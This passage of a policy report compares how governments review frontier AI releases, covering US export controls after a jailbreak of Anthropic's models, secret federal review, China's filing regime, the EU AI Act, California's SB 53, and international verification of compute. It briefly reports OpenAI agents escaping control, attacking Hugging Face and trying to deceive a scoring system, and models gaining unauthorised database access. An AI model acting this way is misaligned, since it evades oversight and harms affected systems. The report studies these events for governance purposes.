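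Talks then took place almost daily. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials, who promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic addressed their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had a strong financial reason to settle quickly, because it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public a few weeks earlier, when investors valued it at more than $900 billion.

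On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He cited "significant progress" and wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to passages quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed blocked. Restoring Mythos before Fable makes some sense if the main worry was that the public would get round Fable's safeguards, since Mythos went only to organisations the government had approved.

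Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic gave its fullest account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were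 extremely strong.

If this account is right, blocking Fable did little to keep these particular abilities from attackers. But it comes from the company that wanted Fable made available again. An independent tester with Amazon's prompts and access to the same models could repeat the comparison, and a signed record of the results would have given both sides firmer evidence than a verbal description.

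Although Anthropic considered the problem minor, it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's method. The classifier blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- Officials would get earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them.
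- Anthropic would quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued earlier work, so not all of it was a concession. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Officials had no agreed scale when they decided to act. The proposed one would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria.

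### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI faced a milder form of the same control. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had shown officials its plans and limited the launch "at their request". Sam Altman called this bad news, because the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day.

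*Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that such reviews weren't sustainable. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, 12 days after the limited one.

The government didn't impose export controls on GPT-5.6, so OpenAI could in principle have refused. But the government had just shut down a rival's best models, which the Center for American Progress regards as an implicit threat to every later release. That reading is reasonable, although OpenAI might also have agreed because it shared some of the concerns or wanted good relations with officials.

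In remarks carried by PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, argued that the government had dismissed the risks for too long and hadn't hired the experts it needed, which left an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding what to approve. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models. Twelve days is a short delay, but it matters more if companies can't tell in advance whether the next one will last two weeks or six months.

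### The framework that nobody may copy

On 3 August, the White House confirmed that it had completed the voluntary framework on time but wouldn't publish it. According to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026), an official said the administration doesn't release a document just because it is unclassified. Officials showed the document to invited companies but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so those companies have to rely partly on memory for what it says.

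*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people at the 4 August briefings. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release instead of early versions, which should make the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems they uncover.

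The framework excludes models whose weights anyone can download. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *SCOOP*, a Daily Signal report, that officials were considering whether to include them later. The framework also wasn't designed for Chinese developers, who have little reason to volunteer. One source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

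After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) reported that the framework also lacked a process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes harm. One source summarised its definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean", which suggested that the definition was vague.

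The secrecy also affects competition, because a start-up can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Semafor reported fears in the industry that companies that hadn't been briefed would stay out of the review because they knew too little about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left out smaller and open-source developers, and that more than 25 groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published.

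In August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's full text, the names of the companies taking part and the legal basis for the review. It sued four government offices on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

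### Is this licensing by another name?

Adam Conner, who wrote both the October Lawfare article and the Center for American Progress's analysis, argues that the government now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. A company that ignored a request could expect export controls. Conner sees this as licensing in practice, without a law to limit it. In his hypothetical example, a president secretly names one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election but not the other's. Nothing in the executive order would prevent this.

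People who usually oppose AI regulation have reached a similar conclusion. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) claimed that the order had created an involuntary approval system from the start, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology prefers the term "soft compliance". Gao (2026), writing for the Chinese business site Yicai, quotes her view that companies have no room to refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk.

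There is a good case for the government's decision to act quickly on 12 June. Fable was already on sale, and a method for bypassing its safeguards could spread online within hours. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, foreign intelligence services could have used the model to find flaws in American systems while agencies drafted a rule. Export controls were available immediately, and the government could lift them if the danger turned out to be small, which it did. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic believes that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

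Urgency can justify acting first and explaining later, but it is a much weaker reason for withholding the explanation after the emergency has ended or for keeping the review procedure secret for months. Officials have a reason to hide the hacking tests, because developers could train models to do well on them and foreign governments could learn what the NSA considers dangerous. But officials could publish deadlines, the agency responsible, the rules for choosing trusted partners and a way to challenge a decision without revealing the tests.

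The label "licensing" fits some stages better than others. The letter of 12 June required a licence, but only for access by foreigners and only after release. The handling of GPT-5.6 came closer to approval before release, but OpenAI was complying with a request rather than a requirement. The August framework is formally voluntary, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* still described American policy in late September as self-regulation. Several bills would replace this improvised power to block models with a statutory one.

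### China's filing system

China has handled far more releases through a formal procedure. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for any public service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The company tests its service and writes a safety assessment.
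2. It sends this to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, with information about its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office checks the documents, tests the service and may ask for changes.
4. The national CAC reviews the case. If it accepts the filing, the service receives a number and appears on a public list.

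A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model usually needs only a simpler local registration. The measures don't apply to research or internal use that doesn't provide a service to the public in China.

The tests mainly concern what a service will say. A technical document from February 2024, which a similar national standard replaced in November 2025, lists 31 risks, including calls to overthrow the state, discrimination, and violations of privacy or trade secrets. It sets these pass marks:

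| Test | Minimum number of questions tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| General questions across the listed risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test discourages companies from passing the others by refusing everything. But the pass marks would be far too low for catastrophic risks, since a service could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 general questions and still pass. The 2024 document mentions that AI might deceive people or help make biological weapons, but it sets no separate tests for either.

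The CAC counted 302 services that had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, or about 20 a month. The total had passed 600 by November 2025. Approval usually takes several months. Baidu, a Chinese search company, introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and couldn't open it to the general public until the end of August, although part of that wait came before the new rules took effect. In 2024, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company's first application had failed for unclear reasons. The company consulted others in the industry, guessed what to change and passed on its second attempt, after months of work.

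### Speed, leverage and discretion

| Case | What the government used | Time until clearance | Published criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Export licence requirement after release | 14 days for listed organisations, 18 until the controls ended | None |
| Fable 5 | Export licence requirement after release | 18 days | None |
| GPT-5.6 | Request to limit the launch | 12 days | None |
| Public AI services in China | Compulsory assessment and filing | Usually several months | Detailed tests, mainly of content |

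American officials moved much faster than China's regulator, and faster than the FDA's usual ten months for a new drug. But they reviewed only three models, with a cabinet secretary personally involved, and that approach doesn't scale well to dozens of releases a year. China can process hundreds of services because its tests are standardised and provincial offices share the work, but companies still wait months.

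In both countries, the power to delay a release gave officials a great deal of leverage. Within 18 days, Anthropic built a new safeguard and offered the government wider access, even though it disputed the need for the safeguard. Chinese companies prepare keyword lists and train their models to refuse certain questions before they apply. Carpenter and Ezell observed that drug companies adapt to a regulator's preferences. AI companies seem to do the same, even when those preferences have little to do with safety, as with political obedience in China.

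Published tests reduce officials' discretion but don't remove it. The Hangzhou company had access to China's technical requirements and still couldn't tell why it had failed. In the United States, Anthropic didn't know the standard, and Lutnick could change the list of approved users at any time. A right of appeal might have forced him to give reasons, but it probably wouldn't have restored Fable much sooner, because few courts could review classified evidence in less than 18 days.

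It is harder to tell whether any of these decisions made the public safer. Nobody has shown that the June controls prevented an attack, and the government hasn't published the evidence that would help outsiders judge how likely one was. The effect on later releases is also uncertain. OpenAI's limited launch came two weeks after the action against Anthropic, but we can't tell from one example how companies would behave under a permanent law with known tests and deadlines. They might prepare better applications or keep their strongest models for internal use, where neither country's system would require approval.

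## How well do standards and disclosure laws work in practice?

The European Union's AI Act and the American state laws on frontier AI both let developers release a frontier model without official approval. Under the AI Act, developers of the largest models must assess and reduce serious risks, and officials can inspect, restrict and fine them. California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Each large developer must publish its own safety rules, and the state can fine it for breaking them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar.

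These laws are new. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the EU could not fine model developers until August. But the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has already shown some of their gaps.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest duties, such as testing a model and protecting its weights, apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the law presumes pose "systemic risk". A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model isn't dangerous, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold that it considers just as capable. These exceptions make the threshold less likely to go out of date, although officials can only add a model they have noticed.

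*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026. It finds that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The state laws concentrate on mass casualties and very expensive damage, while the EU also includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

The Act describes developers' duties only in general terms. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs must write a safety framework, send officials a report on each new model, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable but must justify the limit. Signing is optional,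 and Meta declined in 2025.

The Code is a substitute for harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Regulators presume that a company following such a standard complies with the law. In 2023 the Commission asked for the first AI standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. Those standards mainly concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, rather than frontier models. The GW Regulatory Studies Center points out that the EU regime relies on the manufacturer's own declaration that its product conforms, so developers would often assess their own compliance even after the standards were finished.

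The delay was one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules in a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus. The amendments did not postpone the duties on frontier models. The new dates below come from Gao's August 2026 report for Yicai on the EU's enforcement powers.

| Rules | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
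| The same duties for models released before August 2025 | Developers have until August 2027 |
| Labels on deepfakes, and notices that a user is talking to an AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks in AI-generated content | In force for new systems since 2 August, and for older ones since 2 December |
| Ban on systems that make explicit images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
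| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

### Four months of enforcement in Brussels

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can now order a developer to make changes as well as fine it. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can also evaluate a model before release. This gives it some of a licensing authority's powers, but developers don't have to wait for the Office to act before releasing a model.

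The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in dealings with the Office, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models.

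The main weakness of EU enforcement is that the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Epoch AI had counted 33 models above the EU threshold by mid-2025, so if all of them were on sale in Europe, the unit would have about one person for each. By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

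The Hugging Face attack happened a few weeks before the Office gained its new powers. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively.

### What California and New York require

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

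The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it measures dangerous abilities, responds to them, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased models. The developer must review this framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days, with its reasons. It must also publish a report on each new model, no later than the model's release, that summarizes the risk assessments and their results.

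The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer chooses another "reasonable schedule".

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
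2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

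New York borrowed most of this for the final version of its RAISE Act, which the governor signed in March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, 2026).

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
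| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum would be €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation.

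New York is also creating an office that can write further rules on reporting and publication. California has no equivalent because lawmakers cut the attorney general's rulemaking power from the final bill, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. However, New York left out California's whistleblower protections, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

New York and California both considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the idea. CSIS reports that the requirement was in the first version of New York's RAISE Act and met fierce opposition. California's lawmakers added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. As passed, the bill only requires developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators.

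### Can anyone check the published frameworks?

In November 2026, a little over a year after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment published a study of the law, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The title comes from a principle in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a state working group wrote after the governor vetoed a stricter bill. Under this principle, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims.

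Singer and colleagues support the law and call it "a critical first step". They argue that rules written too early may entrench bad methods, while waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed, and that a disclosure law helps by producing some of that evidence. They also find that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented, such as models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases.

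But according to the study, California has yet to settle such basic questions as how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Singer and colleagues conclude that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models, must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and should prepare for AI that automates AI research.

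Whether anyone can check a developer's framework depends largely on how much detail the law requires. A California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, but it can do so in either precise or general terms.

The study describes government bodies as having the power to verify companies' claims, but SB 53 gives the state only part of that power. The state receives documents and can sue over false ones, but the law does not authorize it to test a model, inspect an office or order an outside audit.

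The study's contributors know the law well but aren't neutral. Two of them, Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, worked on the 2025 report that inspired the law. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser has moved to OpenAI. These ties make the contributors' doubts about the law more persuasive than their praise for it.

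Outsiders have little other evidence about the first year. Incident reports and internal-risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing annual figures in 2027, but without naming companies.

### What officials still take on trust

Officials take the size of a training run on trust, since neither the EU nor California has an independent measurement of it. It is much harder to check than revenue. Given the average error in Epoch AI's estimates, a model that it put at 10²⁶ FLOP could easily have used 4.5 × 10²⁵ or 2.2 × 10²⁶. Secure chip counters or network taps could eventually narrow this range.

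California's lawmakers anticipated the problem. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, considering whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered. Only the legislature can change the definitions.

Officials also can't tell whether a developer has reported all its tests. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing an unreliable safety test. If the developer runs the test five times, the chance of at least one pass is:

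1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

A summary that mentioned the pass but not the other four attempts might break SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but the attorney general would have to find out about those attempts. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, but they don't have to publish a cryptographic commitment that would reveal later edits.

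The last uncertainty is whether the developer followed its framework. SB 53 made a difference here by turning a company's promises into legal duties. Ayobami (2025) notes in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document describing the model and its risks, even though it had publicly committed to reporting such information. A large developer that published nothing at a model's release would now risk a fine in California.

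A company can still write exceptions into its framework. Ayobami cites a version of Anthropic's policy that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without adequate protection.

Employees are most likely to notice a broken promise, but SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only those responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed this protection. It applies to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators such as METR, although California's general whistleblower law still applies.

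### Rewriting a vague duty

Ayobami cites a promise in Meta's framework that nobody could verify. The framework rated a model as high risk if it provided "significant uplift" towards a catastrophic attack, meaning it made the attack significantly easier. Two honest evaluators could see the same results and disagree about whether the uplift was significant. Ayobami would replace such terms with observable results, such as a research team with the model working more than twice as fast as one without it.

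A vague duty might say: "We will add safeguards before release if a model gives significant uplift towards a biological attack." A version that an outsider could check might read:

1. Before release, an outside evaluator will give a harmless laboratory planning task to 400 biology students. A random half will use the model, and the others only a search engine.
2. If the success rate is more than 10 percentage points higher with the model, the company will not release it until a version with safeguards passes the same test with new students.
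3. Before each test, the company will publish hashes of the model, the task and the scoring guide.
4. Within ten days, the evaluator will send the state the full records of this test and every earlier attempt.

An investigator could compare the records with each line, and the hashes would show whether anyone had changed the task afterwards. The test's reliability also depends on the number of students. If 20% of them succeed without the model, a model that makes no difference would fail by chance about once in 200 tests, and one that doubles the success rate to 40% would pass about once in 70. With only 50 students in each group, the first error would happen about once in 12 tests and the second about once in six.

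A precise test, such as a planning task, might be a poor guide to what a real attacker could do, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. The company and the state would need to replace the test regularly, which is easier if it is in a framework than in a statute.

### California sues OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in SB 53. California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks the governor should not have vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

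The definitions help explain the state's view. The attack is not known to have injured anyone, and nothing suggests that it caused close to $1 billion in damage. It comes closest to the fourth kind of incident, because hundreds of agents tried to deceive OpenAI's scoring system, but that definition also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York uses almost the same definitions, so its 72-hour deadline would probably not have made a difference.

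California acted under other laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, issued a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments properly and misled the public about its safety practices. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

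The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two totals may be based on different definitions of an incident. If they are comparable, the public didn't know about roughly two thirds of the cases.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and pointed to its technical reports, the independent reports it has published and its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says it will keep working with Bonta's office. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

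Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the fines would total only $400,000, but it could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its practices could matter far more than the fines.

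### The case for lighter rules, and the replies

Disclosure laws place few demands on new companies. A start-up that trains a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations has no duties under SB 53. A start-up that exceeds that threshold but has little revenue must publish a short report on each model, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. However, a small company could still train a dangerous model, and SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers.

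Standards and disclosure laws also don't make companies wait for permission. A company can publish its report and release its model on the same day, whereas the US government's export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 18 days. Rules that don't require a permit can still affect release dates. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard et al., 2026) notes that companies have sometimes released models late in both places, or not at all. The AI Act doesn't apply in the UK, so it can't be the only cause.

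Quick revision is another advantage. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A company can improve its tests within weeks and update its framework, although it can also weaken them. Definitions written into law change more slowly. California can't lower its incident threshold without new legislation, even after an attack that fell below the threshold and so didn't have to be reported.

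Critics object that such laws act only after harm has occurred. Supporters can reply that incident reports and summaries of internal risks warn officials, and that the prospect of a fine makes companies careful. This reply is more convincing in Europe, where the AI Office can restrict a dangerous model. Under SB 53, a California official who read an alarming summary couldn't stop the model and would have to ask a court to act under another law.

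A company might also technically comply by publishing long documents that reveal little. The ban on misleading statements helps, but an accurate statement can still leave out what matters, as Anthropic's public statement about the speed of its research did. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed and the modest ones that passed mirror what companies already do, so a leading developer may not have to change much when it writes a framework.

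Outside audits would make it harder for developers to comply only on paper, and Illinois now requires outside evaluations of frontier models. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, so the Illinois rule could have effects well beyond the state. Congress could end that wider influence by overriding state AI laws, as the Senate draft of September 2026 would do.

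## Could countries verify each other's compliance?

A US licensing authority could stop an American company from training a model, but it couldn't send inspectors into a Chinese data centre or fine a Chinese laboratory. The United States does control exports of advanced chips, and the EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. But these powers don't let a government see what another country's laboratories or armed forces train for their own use.

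A country that restricts its own developers may also fall behind one that doesn't. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think lawmakers in the United States and China have backed away from stricter rules partly for this reason. No regulator has authority over every country, so countries that distrust each other would have to replace the national licence with an agreement. Each would apply the same limits at home and check that the others did too.

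### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, divide the task into four claims about a country's large-scale AI computing:

1. Its declared chips did the work it described.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. Its declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. It has no undeclared data centres, and no large stock of chips spread over smaller sites.

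Proofs of training, attestation and network taps help verify the first three claims but do little to verify the fourth. To check the fourth, the verifier needs evidence about where chips went, who built what, and where large amounts of power are being used.

A cheater only has to evade the weakest check. Suppose a verifier would catch a breach of any of the first three claims 90% of the time, but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time. A sensible cheater would build the hidden data centre, and better proofs of declared training wouldn't improve the verifier's chances of finding it.

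The hidden site wouldn't have to be enormous. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. With 20,000 of them, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. In principle, each could check all four claims without the others.

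| Layer | Checking declared work | Dealing with hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Chips refuse to run without approval |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic with the declared work | Sealed servers refuse to run without approval |
| Physical sensors | Trusted computers repeat samples of the work, and power readings reveal unexplained chip use | Inspectors track chips from the factory until disposal |
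| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report false declarations | Employees, builders or suppliers report secret sites |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between employees' accounts | Inspectors question people who might know of secret sites |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for evidence of false declarations | Agencies search for secret sites |

The layers have different weaknesses. Chips can give the most detailed account of their own work, but nobody can repair a design flaw in a chip after manufacture, so flawed chips would have to be replaced. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Operators can add sensors and taps to existing chips, but these devices measure from outside, and a small violation could go undetected within their margin of error.

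People could expose attempts to defeat the technical layers. One expert told Baker and colleagues that changing a finished chip design normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail, so a government planting a flaw would have to involve many employees. A government that hid a data centre underwater to avoid satellites might need one of the few companies that know how to build one.

Large projects also involve many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 94%. For a team of 20, it would be 18%. Governments would use small, carefully chosen teams for secret work, and AI that automates research will make small teams more capable.

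The layers also overlap less than the table suggests. Locked chips prevent hidden training only after the parties have found the factories that could make unlocked ones and dealt with the millions of older chips that have no lock. Setting up that layer therefore still requires chip tracking, inspections or intelligence. Baker and colleagues think states could set up the personnel layers fairly quickly, but expect that determined states could evade the technical ones until research makes substantial progress.

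### A plan for harder conditions

Baker and colleagues cover only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, another report from July 2025, started from four more pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can split training between distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites need checking too.
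- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing can do.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

Harack and colleagues still conclude that states could verify many agreements. Some, such as agreements to run a joint fund or laboratory, need no new technology to verify. States couldn't yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but the researchers think they could after about five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons, because the devices move around and armies won't want rivals to examine them.

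Their main proposal depends on a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Each country's own data centres would make cryptographic commitments to their data and code. The country would later send the encrypted originals to the neutral site. Computers there would check them against the commitments, test whether the work had followed the rules and release only the result. The commitments could come from security features in existing AI chips or from new devices on the network cables. Using both would help if one proved insecure.

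Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, while new features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing. They acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of monitoring networks on this scale are uncertain, so the shorter estimate is best read as what might be possible in an emergency.

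States would also face political choices. They could exempt gaming chips and older hardware, which would make an agreement easier to reach but leave some AI work unchecked. They could delay inspections until military information was less sensitive, but they would then find violations later. The location of the neutral data centre also matters, because the host country could seize it if the agreement collapsed.

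The two studies disagree about how much verification can rely on people. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could each provide meaningful evidence, while Harack and colleagues consider personnel-based checks too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. Both studies consider technical verification feasible, but this shared conclusion is weaker evidence than it might appear, because Miles Brundage contributed to both reports and neither group had a full working system to test.

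### MIRI's three goals

MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work starts from what states would need to establish. MIRI is particularly interested in agreements to halt development because it believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. The *Summary* sets three goals.

The first is to locate the chips. MIRI recommends tracking chips instead of data centres, because many data centres don't train AI and only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

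States would then have to confirm that those chips weren't doing large training runs. If a country said it used them only to run finished models, inspectors could check its logs, repeat some of the work, or learn what its power draw and network traffic look like in ordinary use. The parties could also limit the speed of connections between chips, since large training runs need fast ones, or produce chips that can't be used for training. Today's specialised chips for running models wouldn't be enough, because their makers didn't design them to stop a determined state from training on them.

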